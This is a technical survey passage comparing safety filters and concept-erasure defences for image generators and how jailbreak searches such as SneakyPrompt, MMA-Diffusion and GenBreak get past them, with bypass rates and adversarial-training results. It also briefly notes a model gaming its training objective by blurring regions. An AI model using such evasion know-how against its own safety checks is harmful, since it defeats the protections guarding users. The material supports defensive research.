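If a red team finds that an image system draws a kind of prohibited picture that nobody had anticipated, a developer using Latent Guard can name the concept, compute its embedding once and add it to the list. The filter will check for it from the next request on. Liu and colleagues give the example of a new president's name after an election. The test with 145 new concepts is good evidence that this works, because none of them were in the mapping layer's training data. The new entry should cover synonyms and many adversarial spellings as well as the prompt that the red team found.

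Each entry added to the list can also cause the filter to block harmless prompts. At a fixed threshold, adding an entry never unblocks a prompt, so the number of wrongful blocks can only stay the same or rise. Liu and colleagues don't report how this number changes as the list grows, which a developer who adds an entry after every red-team finding would want to know.

Some harms also have no name that a developer could add. A hateful picture may combine a group of people with an animal, although neither would be objectionable alone. The visual synonyms that testers found in DALL·E 3 pose a similar problem. The developer could list the whole combination as a phrase, but the next combination would probably need its own entry, and listing the parts separately would block ordinary requests. Latent Guard also compares the prompt with one concept at a time, so it does not add up several weak matches.

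CoPro can't show how serious this weakness is, because the language model wrote every unsafe caption around one named concept. I2P is a better guide. It contains about 4,700 prompts from real users of image generators, many of which avoid explicit words. When Liu and colleagues mixed these prompts with harmless captions, Latent Guard classified 70.1 percent correctly. This figure may slightly understate the filter's accuracy. Without any defence, only 36.5 percent of the images from I2P prompts were flagged as inappropriate, so some of the prompts it let through may have been harmless in practice.

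### GuardT2I: turning the embedding back into text

*GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that a nonsense prompt works only if the text encoder turns it into something meaningful. The filter translates the encoder's output back into ordinary language and compares the translation with what the user typed.

The translator is a language model with extra cross-attention layers that take in the prompt's embedding. It learned from 10 million captions drawn from LAION-COCO, a large public collection. For each caption, the encoder computed the embedding e, and the language model learned to reproduce the caption's words y_1 to y_n by minimising

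−Σ_t log p(y_t | y_0, …, y_{t−1}; e)

This loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to each correct word, given the earlier words and the embedding. Training needs no labels for safe and unsafe text, and Yang and colleagues state that it needs no adversarial prompts either. They deliberately left the training data unfiltered, because a model that had never seen explicit captions might not be able to express what an unsafe embedding means.

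One check looks for any of 25 forbidden words in the translation. A second uses an existing sentence-similarity model to compare the translation with the original prompt. In the published examples, harmless captions come back almost unchanged, with similarity scores between 0.90 and 1.00, while adversarial prompts score between 0.01 and 0.37.

The similarity check alone performs nearly as well as both checks together. Yang and colleagues tested each check on four sets of prompts and got an average AUC of 59.7 for the forbidden words and 94.6 for similarity, compared with 95.6 for the two combined. GuardT2I therefore mainly detects mismatches between a prompt's wording and its meaning to the encoder, and only secondarily detects harm. A prompt that describes something violent in plain language should come back nearly unchanged, so the filter depends on its list of 25 forbidden words to catch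 it. A visual synonym should pass both checks, because its wording and meaning agree and neither contains a forbidden word.

The results for each attack are below. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the filter blocks when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of unsafe ones. To measure the attack success rate, Yang and colleagues instead set the threshold so that the filter blocked 5 percent of harmless prompts, and they looked only at adult content.

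| Source of prompts | AUC | False positive rate at 95% detection | Attack success rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 99.9 | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 98.9 | 6.6% | 10.2% |
| P4D | 98.4 | 41.7% | 8.8% |
| SneakyPrompt | 97.9 | 6.5% | 9.9% |
| I2P, sexual prompts | 93.1 | 25.5% | 26.4% |
| I2P, all prompts | 92.6 | 35.0% | not measured |

The average false positive rate is 19.3 percent, or nearly one harmless request in five, which few companies would accept. But the average doesn't describe any of these attacks well. P4D has a high AUC but the worst false positive rate, presumably because the filter gives a small share of its prompts almost the same scores as harmless ones. Catching those few requires a much stricter threshold.

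I2P is hard in a different way because people wrote its prompts in natural language, which leaves less mismatch for GuardT2I to find. At a tolerable 5 percent false positive rate, about a quarter of the sexual prompts still succeeded. The version of OpenAI's moderation service at the time had a lower false positive rate than GuardT2I on SneakyPrompt (4.4 percent) and P4D (25.4 percent), but a far higher one on MMA-Diffusion (40.2 percent).

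If the filter misses a prompt, the developer can add a forbidden word without retraining, much as with Latent Guard. Yang and colleagues suggest adding Donald Trump's name to fix one of their own failures, a prompt for a fake news picture of him. This would presumably also block legitimate pictures of him.

The GuardT2I paper also reports a fresh-search test, which Liu and colleagues did not run. The test used a version of MMA-Diffusion that had full knowledge of the filter and searched for prompts that would both get past it and produce an unsafe image. As the search gave more weight to getting past the filter, the share of the 100 prompts that did so rose from 33 to 71 percent, while the share of those that then produced an unsafe image fell from 36 to 13 percent. The share that did both stayed between 9 and 16 percent.

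These aims conflict because a nonsense prompt has to look different from what it means, and GuardT2I blocks prompts with that difference. With twice as many search steps, which took about 30 minutes per prompt, success rose from 16 to 24 percent. On 100 prompts, that rise could be chance, but it gives no reason to think the search had reached its limit. The search also belongs to the same family as the one that produced one of the stored sets. A search that writes readable sentences, such as FLIRT or DREAM, wouldn't face the same conflict, because its prompts can look like what they mean.

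### Does a filter need red-team prompts?

The two papers used different prompts and measures, so their scores don't show which filter is better. In *AEIOU*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran both filters on the same prompt sets, along with their own filter. AEIOU uses the text encoder's attention heads, the parallel units inside each layer that pick out different aspects of the text. For each head, it finds the direction that best separates unsafe from harmless prompts, then scores a new prompt by its average position along these directions.

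Wang and colleagues trained one version of AEIOU with red-team prompts and another with only harmless captions and ordinary unsafe prompts. Because both versions use the same method, comparing them shows what the red-team prompts add. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts each filter caught, with wrongful blocks in the last row.

| Test prompts | Latent Guard | GuardT2I | AEIOU without red-team prompts | AEIOU with red-team prompts |
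|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 77.5% | 83.7% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| SneakyPrompt | 24.3% | 88.4% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 59.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| P4D | 63.6% | 85.7% | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| I2P, milder prompts | 24.5% | 59.3% | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| I2P, more harmful prompts | 35.8% | 61.6% | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| Prompts from the forum 4chan | 97.2% | 86.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Harmless captions, wrongly blocked | 14.0% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

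GuardT2I caught more of the prompts in every adversarial set than Latent Guard did and wrongly blocked fewer harmless captions. Latent Guard did better only on the 4chan prompts, which are mostly openly derogatory statements. This fits how the two filters work, since openly hateful language is easy to match with a listed concept and gives GuardT2I little mismatch to detect.

Latent Guard's 24.3 percent on SneakyPrompt is surprisingly low, given the 80.6 percent accuracy in its own paper. If half of the prompts in that earlier test were safe, as in CoPro's main test, Latent Guard must have caught at least 61 percent of the unsafe ones. A likely reason for the drop is that Liu and colleagues used SneakyPrompt to replace only the concept word in captions like those they had trained on, whereas Wang and colleagues used it to produce whole attack prompts. A different list or threshold could also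 have contributed.

The two AEIOU columns give the most direct evidence on whether red-team prompts help, and they differ by at most one percentage point. On P4D, the version without red-team prompts did slightly better. Wang and colleagues attribute this to adversarial and ordinary unsafe prompts having similar meanings inside the encoder, even though they look different to people. If that's right, a filter that uses the encoder's representations can learn most of what it needs from ordinary unsafe text.

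This doesn't prove that red-team prompts are useless, for two reasons. First, the scores are so close to 100 percent that there was hardly any room for improvement, as with the red-team set for DALL·E 3. Second, the scores may overstate how well AEIOU works. The harmless prompts were all photo captions from COCO, which look quite unlike both nonsense strings and the elaborate prompts that people write for image generators. A filter could therefore score well by rejecting anything that doesn't look like a COCO caption. Such a filter would do much worse with real users, whose harmless prompts don't look like COCO captions either.

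These were also stored prompts that nobody had adapted to AEIOU. For adaptive attacks, Wang and colleagues do recommend using red-team prompts. They propose attacking the finished filter, then adding to its training data the prompts that get through. Such prompts are slow to find, so the training gives each one extra weight. They state that this reduces the success rate of adaptive attacks. Red-team prompts plausibly help most here, because they are the cases that ordinary unsafe text failed to prepare the filter for.

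A newer search could supply many more such prompts. *GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, trained a small language model to write readable prompts that both pass safety filters and yield harmful images. On three commercial services, between 30 and 70 percent of its prompts for nudity succeeded when each was used to generate a single image. The training rewards variety, partly on the grounds that more varied examples would be better for fine-tuning safety filters.

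But this use of the prompts is only a suggestion. None of the paper's claimed contributions involves retraining a filter, so GenBreak's success against existing filters is not evidence that a filter trained on its prompts would be safer. A proper test would fine-tune a filter on some of the prompts, count the harmless requests it then blocks, and run both GenBreak and an unrelated search against it.

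Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, tested adversarial training on filters that check text alone, with no image system involved. The training cut the bypass rate from 87.9 percent to at most 1.8 percent on attack families seen in training, and from 85.1 percent to at most 2.0 percent on unseen ones. However, a new search guided by the filter's score still got 47 of 50 harmful texts through.

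## PromptSafe and SafePatch: safety modules added to an existing generator

Filters such as Latent Guard and GuardT2I refuse unsafe requests, while changing the generator's weights risks spoiling harmless pictures. Some researchers instead leave the weights unchanged and train a small module that steers the generator towards a safe version of the request. The module can rewrite the prompt, add a vector in front of it, correct the denoising, or repaint part of the unfinished picture.

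PromptSafe and SafePatch were trained mainly on ordinary unsafe prompts and images, so their scores on prompts found by search methods show how well that training carries over to attacks it didn't include.

### Rewriting the prompt

In *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, POSI, to rewrite unsafe prompts before the generator receives them. They took prompts from I2P, a collection of real users' prompts, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write a clean version of each. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the 3,390 resulting pairs to imitate these rewrites. Imitation alone reduced the share of inappropriate images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 only from 49 to 38 percent.

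Wu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. The model rewrote 842 other prompts, Stable Diffusion drew ten images for each rewrite, and the model received the reward

R = 5(1 − q) + min(0.31, a) − β log[π(x′|x) / π₀(x′|x)]

Here q is the image classifier Q16's estimate of the probability that the images are inappropriate, and a is the CLIP similarity between the images and the rewritten prompt x′. The last term penalises the model π for drifting from π₀, the version trained only to imitate. This second stage reduced the share of inappropriate images to 24 percent.

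The reward protects the user's meaning only indirectly. It compares the images with the rewritten prompt, not the original x, which Wu and colleagues chose because it made training more stable. A model that rewrote every request as "a bowl of fruit" would therefore still get the full similarity score, and only the penalty for drifting keeps the rewrite close to the original. When Wu and colleagues added POSI to defences that steer generation away from unsafe concepts, the match between image and original prompt fell by 12 percent on average.

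Because Q16 supplied both the reward and part of the test score, the model could have learned to score well on Q16 without making images safer. Wu and colleagues checked this with MHSC, a separate classifier, and the share of inappropriate images still fell by about half, from 25 to 13 percent. The rewriter also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was not used in training, because its output is ordinary text that any generator can take as a prompt. There the share fell from 45 to 25 percent.

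All of these figures come from stored-prompt tests on 300 I2P prompts that Wu and colleagues held out of training. On another 30 prompts, made by inserting phrases into a fixed template, the rate fell from 72 to 26 percent. The experiments are now dated, but they introduced the method of pairing each unsafe prompt with a safe rewrite, which both PromptSafe and SafePatch use.

### PromptSafe: a learned vector with a gate

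*PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a module that leaves the user's words unchanged and places a soft prompt in front of them. A soft prompt is a learned embedding that occupies the position of a word but doesn't correspond to any real one. The generator processes it along with the rest of the prompt, which shifts the image towards safe content.

The training data consists only of text. Jing and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite unsafe prompts in four categories (sexual, violent, political and disturbing). They kept a pair only if the original and the rewrite had a CLIP similarity of at least 0.7 and the rewrite produced a safe image, which left 572 pairs. They do not describe using adversarial search to create this data.

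Training never changes the denoising network, but it does use the network's noise predictions. Let ε_u be the prediction for an unsafe prompt and ε_s the prediction for its safe rewrite. A tilde marks the prediction for the same prompt with the soft prompt in front. Jing and colleagues adjust the soft prompt to minimise the average of

λ · max(0, ‖ε̃_u − ε_s‖² − ‖ε̃_u − ε_u‖² + M) + (1 − λ) · ‖ε̃_s − ε_s‖²

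The part of the loss weighted by λ falls to zero once the steered prediction is closer to the safe one than to the unsafe one by a margin M. The other part penalises any effect on the safe rewrites, which stand in for harmless requests. With λ at 0.1, 66.5 percent of sexual prompts still gave unsafe images. With λ at 0.8, 1.0 percent did, but the CLIP score dropped from 26.33 to 20.34, so the pictures matched their prompts much less closely. Jing and colleagues recommend values between 0.6 and 0.7.

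Even a well-balanced soft prompt would disturb some harmless pictures if it always acted at full strength. PromptSafe therefore adds a gate, a small classifier on top of CLIP's text encoder that gives each prompt a toxicity score γ between 0 and 1. The module multiplies the soft prompt by γ, so a prompt that scores 0.99 gets nearly the full correction and one that scores 0.07 gets almost none. The gate is in effect a prompt filter that adjusts the strength of the correction, whereas other filters would refuse the prompt.

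Jing and colleagues trained one soft prompt for each of four categories and used them together on Stable Diffusion 1.4. PromptGuard, in the table below, is an earlier soft-prompt module trained on edited images.

| Test prompts | Unsafe images, no defence | PromptGuard | PromptSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four training categories | 38.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Five other I2P categories | 14.5% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
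| MMA-Diffusion, sexual | 88.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| CogMorph attack | 13.75% | not reported | 1.25% |
| RT-Attack | 8.40% | not reported | 0.42% |

The five other categories (self-harm, shocking content, hate, illegal activity and harassment) were absent from training by name, though "shocking" is probably close to the "disturbing" prompts that PromptSafe did train on. The MMA-Diffusion prompts are sexual, which the training covered, but they are strings of tokens that look nothing like GPT-4o's tidy pairs. On these prompts, the share of unsafe images fell from 88.0 to 1.5 percent, which is strong evidence that the soft prompt responds to what a prompt means to the generator and not just to how it reads. The evidence that PromptSafe outperforms PromptGuard on them is weaker, since the percentages could represent as few as three unsafe images against six, out of 200.

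These tests use stored prompts. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) describes MMA-Diffusion's prompts as a public collection of 1,000. For CogMorph and RT-Attack, Jing and colleagues generated 200 prompts and compared the generator with and without the module, apparently on the same prompts. Even the unprotected generator produced few unsafe images from them, so those two rows leave little room to measure the module's effect.

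#### Harmless prompts

On captions from COCO, the CLIP score fell only from 26.56 to 26.30. This is an easy test, because the gate learned to recognize harmless prompts from captions of the same kind. On T2I-Eval, whose prompts have a different style, the score fell from 26.74 to 26.30, which is still better than PromptGuard's 25.66. The gate accounts for much of this result. In a separate comparison, the CLIP score was 26.34 with the gate on and 22.55 with it off.

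PromptSafe's gate classified 93 percent of harmless prompts correctly. A prompt filter that wrongly flagged the other 7 percent would give those users no picture, while PromptSafe gives them a somewhat altered one. That is a much smaller problem for the user, but it would not appear in the usual count of wrongful refusals.

#### Other generators

Jing and colleagues ran two different tests on other generators. In one, they trained new soft prompts for each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, from 1.4 to 2.1, and unsafe images became rare on all of them. This means that the method works on other generators when the soft prompts are retrained, but not that a module trained for one generator can be reused on another.

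Without retraining, the soft prompt from Stable Diffusion 1.4 remained effective on version 1.5 but gave weaker protection on Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL. For sexual content, the unsafe share dropped by a little over 18 percent on SDXL, compared with a drop from 72.6 to 2.0 percent on version 1.4.

This is mostly due to the text encoder. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, a soft prompt is a list of 768 numbers that has meaning only in one encoder's embedding space. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 use the same encoder, so a vector that means "safer" in one means the same in the other. Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL use encoders whose vectors have different lengths, so the soft prompt must be converted to fit, and after conversion it may no longer point in a useful direction.

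The encoder may not be the full explanation, however, because versions 1.4 and 1.5 also have closely related denoising networks, and the soft prompt was trained using that network's predictions. Testing the prompt on a generator with the same encoder but an unrelated denoising network would distinguish between the two explanations.

#### Attacks on the module itself

PromptSafe depends heavily on its gate. If an unsafe prompt gets a low score, the module barely applies the soft prompt, however good that soft prompt is. Jing and colleagues therefore attacked the gate directly, with full knowledge of it, by computing small changes to the prompt's embedding that would mislead it. Its accuracy on unsafe prompts fell from 99.1 to 69.6 percent, and the share of unsafe images rose from 6.25 to 11.0 percent. (The 6.25 percent baseline comes from a shorter training run, so it is higher than the 2.4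 percent in the table.)

That rise is modest given how badly the gate did. The average score of unsafe prompts fell only to 0.59, so the soft prompt still acted at more than half strength. A filter that simply accepts or rejects prompts lacks this partial protection. Results for harmless prompts also worsened, with their average score rising from 0.07 to 0.34 and the CLIP score falling from 26.10 to 24.59.

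This attack is Jing and colleagues' closest equivalent to a fresh-search test, because it ran against the finished gate. But it altered embeddings, while a website user can only alter words, and real prompts might not be able to produce the embeddings that fooled the gate. On the other hand, the attack targeted only the gate, whereas a search like FLIRT or SneakyPrompt would keep any prompt that produced an unsafe picture, whichever part of the module had failed. In another test, Jing and colleagues tampered with the training of the soft prompt, and 9.13 percent of images were then unsafe. That attack requires access to the developer's training run and has little to do with red-team prompts.

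### SafePatch: a correction at every denoising step

A soft prompt can influence the picture only through the text. SafePatch, the module that Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) present in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, acts inside the denoising. At each step, the original network predicts the noise as usual, and the module adds a correction:

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t, c) + S_φ(z_t, t, c, s)

Here z_t and c are again the noisy image and the prompt's embedding, and the original network ε_θ stays frozen. The module S_φ also receives a short safety instruction s, such as one to add clothes to a person. A language model derives this instruction automatically. A cross-attention layer links the instruction to the parts of the image it concerns, so the correction can change those parts and leave the background alone.

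The core of the module is a trainable copy of the first half of the denoising network, the part that compresses the noisy image. The copy starts with the original's learned weights. It connects to the original through layers whose weights start at zero, so the module changes nothing at first and gains influence only as training adjusts those layers.

SafePatch's training data took more work to build than PromptSafe's. Meng and colleagues collected unsafe prompts from Lexica, a website where people share prompts and pictures. A language model changed only the unsafe phrases, and the generator they wanted to protect drew several images from each safe version. Automatic detectors discarded unsafe images, a vision-language model discarded those missing part of the scene, and people reviewed the rest. Each training example combines the original unsafe prompt, an instruction and a safe image.

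In training, Meng and colleagues add noise ε to the safe image and give both networks the unsafe prompt u. The module learns to minimise the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c_u) − S_φ(z_t, t, c_u, s)‖²

Given an unsafe prompt, the frozen network predicts the wrong noise for a safe picture, and the module has to correct the error. Training on ordinary photographs with harmless captions teaches the module to leave the prediction alone when it needs no correction. On COCO captions, the CLIP score was 31.46 with the module and 31.28 without it, and FID also stayed about the same (24.90 and 25.22), so the module did no measurable harm to ordinary pictures.

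This training data contains no attack prompts. Meng and colleagues state that the defender has no prior knowledge of specific adversarial prompts, so the results on SneakyPrompt and Ring-A-Bell test the module against search methods it never trained on. The table gives the share of unsafe images, with two older defences for comparison. SLD steers generation away from unsafe concepts without retraining, and ESD is the early concept-erasure method.

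| Test prompts | No defence | SLD | ESD | SafePatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual | 23% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Ring-A-Bell, nudity | 81% | 82% | 21% | 6% |
| I2P, violence | 32% | 14% | 26% | 8% |
| Ring-A-Bell, violence | 96% | 70% | 86% | 24% |
| SneakyPrompt | 55% | 3% | 36% | 9% |

For nudity, almost as few unsafe images remained with Ring-A-Bell's prompts as with those of ordinary users. For violence, three times as many remained, 24 percent against 8. SafePatch removed 75 percent of the violent images from both sets of prompts, but more remained from Ring-A-Bell's because its prompts were much more effective to begin with. This is a good sign for how the training generalises, but if a company's users had Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts, about one in four of the resulting images would still be violent.

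Meng and colleagues describe SafePatch as outperforming the competing defences, but SLD did better on SneakyPrompt, with 3 percent of images flagged as unsafe against SafePatch's 9 percent. They add that Q16 tends to flag borderline safe images, and that they found no unsafe images when they inspected SafePatch's output themselves. The same inspection might have lowered SLD's figure too. SLD still did much worse overall, since it gave no protection against Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts.

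Meng and colleagues don't say whether they replayed stored prompts or reran the searches with SafePatch in place. This hardly matters for Ring-A-Bell, because it searches with only a text encoder, which SafePatch leaves unchanged, so a new search would yield the same kind of prompts. The 24 and 6 percent figures are therefore fair estimates of what Ring-A-Bell can do, but they don't measure what an attacker who adapted to SafePatch could do.

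SneakyPrompt adapts to its target, so the difference between stored prompts and a fresh search matters. Until someone reports a fresh search, the 9 percent is best treated as a result for stored prompts, and it probably underestimates the danger.

SafePatch has to be trained again for each new generator. Meng and colleagues did this for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, and the unsafe share on I2P fell from 14.8 to 1.5 percent and from 12.4 to 0.8 percent, respectively. Elsewhere the same paper reports an unsafe share of 24 percent for Stable Diffusion 2.1 on I2P, so these lower figures probably rest on a different selection or measure. Meng and colleagues call this retraining transferability, but the comparable PromptSafe test is the one that retrained the soft prompts, not the one without retraining. SafePatch also adds computation to every image, because half a denoising network has to run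 alongside the original at each step. PromptSafe took 0.58 seconds per image, the same as the unprotected generator.

### GuardPaint: repairing the unfinished picture

PromptSafe and SafePatch were both tested mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, August 2026) covers more recent designs such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. It lets the generator work normally until the picture has taken shape, usually after 70 to 80 percent of the denoising. A network called the auditor then checks the intermediate picture for nudity and violence and marks the unsafe region. An inpainter, a model that fills in part of a picture, proposes five repairs. GuardPaint scores them for safety, match to the prompt and visible seams, and puts the best one back into the generation. If none passes, generation continues with the original picture, so the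 user may get the unsafe image.

Dhoot and colleagues trained the auditor on 82,000 images with prompts or captions, drawn from public collections and labelled by a vision-language model as safe, nudity or violence. On images not used in training, it recognised 78 percent of the nudity and 89 percent of the violence. They trained the inpainter first on about 2,000 unsafe images, each with a mask over the unsafe region and a safe replacement, and then on examples labelled only as safe or unsafe. In early attempts at this second stage, the inpainter met the training objective by filling the masked region with plain blue, and in later ones by smudging it. It began painting clothes only after they penalised large distortions.

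Dhoot and colleagues call the inpainter's unsafe training prompts "adversarial", but the sources they list are public image collections and machine-written captions, not output from the attacks they tested. They do say, in discussing limitations, that they calibrated the auditor's thresholds and the policy that proposes repairs on a fixed set of prompts and attack families, but they don't name the families. If these were the same five on which they then tested GuardPaint, the results show how it performs against familiar attacks, and a search method from outside the set could get past it more often.

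The five attacks are SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell, PGJ and DACA. PGJ searches text embeddings with help from ChatGPT, and DACA has a language model rewrite the request in harmless-looking words. Dhoot and colleagues report a lower attack success rate for every combination of attack and generator. These are the figures they single out:

| Attack | Generator | No defence | GuardPaint | Relative reduction |
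|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8.25% | 1.94% | 76% |
| SneakyPrompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.00% | 1.79% | 74% |
| SneakyPrompt | FLUX.1-dev | 8.25% | 6.99% | 15% |
| MMA-Diffusion | SDXL | 5.25% | 3.92% | 25% |
| MMA-Diffusion | FLUX.1-dev | 4.25% | 2.44% | 43% |

The protection seems to depend more on the generator than on the attack. SneakyPrompt's success fell by three quarters on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but very little on FLUX.1-dev. Dhoot and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because newer FLUX-type generators can partly override a repair that comes too early, which leaves a blurred patch. The inpainter is also always a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, whatever the generator. They describe MMA-Diffusion's success on SDXL as reduced to near zero, but it fell by only a quarter.

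The smaller reductions may not be real. Dhoot and colleagues took the undefended rates from a published benchmark, JailBreakDiffBench, and measured only the defended ones. The undefended rates are all multiples of 0.25 percent, which fits 400 attempts, but the defended rates are not, which suggests the two sets of rates came from different numbers of attempts. Even with 400 attempts on each side, a difference like 8.25 against 6.99 percent could easily be due to chance. The undefended rates are also very low. SneakyPrompt succeeded 7 percent of the time in the benchmark but 55 percent of the time in SafePatch's tests on the almost identical version 1.4, so the two modules' scores can't be compared.

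The benchmark supplies a standard way of generating attack prompts, but Dhoot and colleagues don't specify whether the attacks searched for prompts against the generator with GuardPaint attached. The borrowed baselines make it more likely that the attacks reused existing prompts. The researchers acknowledge that someone who knows the auditor could search for images it fails to flag, so that no repair would start, and they leave such attacks as an open threat. They also expect to recalibrate the thresholds whenever new attack families appear, which would make red-team prompts a regular part of maintaining GuardPaint.

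The auditor's quick check is the only delay for a harmless request, but repairs are slow. In a small trial with attack prompts and up to five repairs per picture, the average time was 32 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 136 seconds on FLUX.1-dev.

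## R.A.C.E. and AdvUnlearn: adversarial training inside concept erasure

Safety modules such as PromptSafe and SafePatch are separate from the generator, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the generator without them. Concept erasure instead changes the weights. Used alone, it mostly changes how the generator responds to one name for a concept, and a search can usually find another input that brings the concept back. In 2024, two research groups tried to fix this with adversarial training, which alternates between finding inputs on which a model fails and updating the model on them. R.A.C.E. trains the denoising network this way, and AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder.

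Both groups worked with early versions of Stable Diffusion, mainly 1.4, so their results are now dated. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) retested AdvUnlearn and found that it stopped nearly every text-based attack, but that one embedding-based attack still succeeded about half the time.

### How ESD erases a concept

Both methods extend Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) proposed ESD as a low-compute alternative to filtering the training images and training a new model. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 had used 150,000 GPU-hours to filter and retrain, but on the I2P prompts their model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. ESD needs only the concept's name and 1,000 small updates to the weights, without any images.

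The aim is to make an image less likely the more clearly it shows the concept. Let P_old(x) be the probability that the original model generates image x, and P_old(c|x) the probability that x shows concept c. The new model should then satisfy

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c|x)^η

where η sets the strength of the erasure. Take two images that were equally likely before, and set η to 1. If the first shows the concept with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.01, the first becomes 90 times less likely than the second.

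These probabilities are impractical to compute for a diffusion model, but Bayes' rule turns the expression into one about noise predictions, which the network does supply. ESD minimises the average of

‖Φ_new(z_t, c) − [Φ_old(z_t) − η(Φ_old(z_t, c) − Φ_old(z_t))]‖²

Here Φ_old is a frozen copy of the original denoising network, Φ_new is the copy being trained, and z_t is again the noisy image at step t. The symbol c now stands for the text vectors of the concept's name, and Φ_old(z_t) is the prediction for an empty prompt.

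The difference in round brackets is what the concept's name adds to the prediction. Normal generation exaggerates this difference, but ESD subtracts it, so the name pushes the picture away from the concept. If one number in the prediction is 0.5 with an empty prompt and 0.7 with the word "nudity", and η is 1, the new network learns to predict 0.3.

Gandikota and colleagues recommend changing different layers for different concepts. The cross-attention layers respond to particular words, so changing only those layers removes Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him and leaves other painters' styles mostly intact. The remaining layers contribute to a subject whether or not the prompt mentions it, so they are the better choice for nudity, which many prompts produce without any explicit word.

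ESD is still used as a baseline, for example in *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which erases concepts from flow-matching models, a newer family of generators.

### Why an erased concept stays within reach

Gandikota and colleagues claimed that users could not get around ESD's erasure even with access to the weights, but prompt searches soon did. Other researchers tested a model from which ESD had erased nudity, using 142 prompts from I2P. The model produced nude images 14 percent of the time with the original prompts and 80 percent of the time after UnlearnDiffAtk modified them.

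The loss suggests why, since its only text is c, the concept's name, and nothing in it directly controls what the network does with other vectors. Some of the erasure spreads to similar inputs because they pass through the same weights, which is why the ordinary prompts mostly failed. But the network can still draw the concept, and a search only has to find vectors that the erasure didn't spread to.

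Xiang and colleagues argue that most erasure methods redirect the link from text to image but leave the visual knowledge in place. Their evidence comes from TINA+, a probe that works backwards from images without using text. By this measure, ESD removed almost nothing, since TINA+ recovered nudity from the ESD version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 39.0 percent of attempts, compared with 42.4 percent for the original model.

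### R.A.C.E.: a search at a single denoising step

An obvious repair is to search for an input that restores the erased concept, train the model on it, and search again after each update. At P4D's speed, however, 3,000 rounds of searching would take about 1,500 hours. In *R.A.C.E.*, Kim, Min and Yang (2024) developed a search fast enough to run before every update.

Kim and colleagues started from the fact that a diffusion model can also classify images. If we add noise to a picture of a church, the network should predict that noise more accurately with the prompt "church" than with "parachute", so the prompt with the smallest error labels the picture. Earlier work had found that this is possible even at a single noise level. They reasoned that a single noise level might also be enough to find vectors that restore an erased concept.

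Their search adds a small change δ to the vectors of the concept's name and adjusts it to minimise

‖n − Φ_new(z_t, c + δ)‖²

where n is the noise in the image. No entry of δ may exceed a limit ε, which they set to 0.1. The search takes ten steps, each of which moves every entry by 0.025 in the direction that reduces the error.

Kim and colleagues tested this short search on a model from which ESD had erased nudity, using the 142 I2P prompts and searching at points 100 steps apart in the 1,000-step process. The model produced nudity again, even though each search considered only one step. The search also restored Van Gogh's style and churches to models from which they had been erased.

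In training, R.A.C.E. finds a new δ for the current network and then updates the weights to minimise

‖Φ_new(z_t, c + δ) − [Φ_old(z_t) − η(Φ_old(z_t, c) − Φ_old(z_t))]‖²

This is ESD's loss, except that the network being trained receives the altered vectors while the target still comes from the concept's plain name. Over thousands of updates, the network learns to treat vectors close to the name's as it treats the name itself. Substituting c + δ throughout the ESD loss gave a worse FID (33.12 against 25.16) and more nude images from I2P prompts (8 percent against 5 percent).

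The loop is practical because each search takes ten gradient calculations at one noise level. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk optimise a prompt over many noise levels and must also produce real tokens, whereas δ can take any value within its limit. The noisy image z_t requires no extra computation, because ESD already generates one for every update. Kim and colleagues trained for 3,000 updates for styles and explicit content and 2,000 for objects.

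### What R.A.C.E. stops

Kim and colleagues started from ESD's weights and ran three search methods. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk use gradients from the target model, so these are fresh-search tests. PEZ uses CLIP to search for tokens that match a target image and needs no access to the denoising network. The tests on explicit concepts used I2P prompts (142 for nudity, 101 for violence and 98 for illegal acts). Each table cell shows the result for ESD first and R.A.C.E. second.

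| Concept | Original prompts | PEZ | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 14% → 5% | 8% → 2% | 75% → 49% | 80% → 47% | 18.88 → 25.16 | 0.793 → 0.745 |
| Violence | 27% → 11% | 13% → 8% | 84% → 75% | 79% → 68% | 21.55 → 28.71 | 0.783 → 0.737 |
| Illegal acts | 29% → 20% | 20% → 13% | 89% → 85% | 85% → 80% | 21.50 → 24.87 | 0.785 → 0.759 |
| Van Gogh | 4% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 26% → 0% | 36% → 4% | 19.16 → 20.65 | 0.800 → 0.802 |
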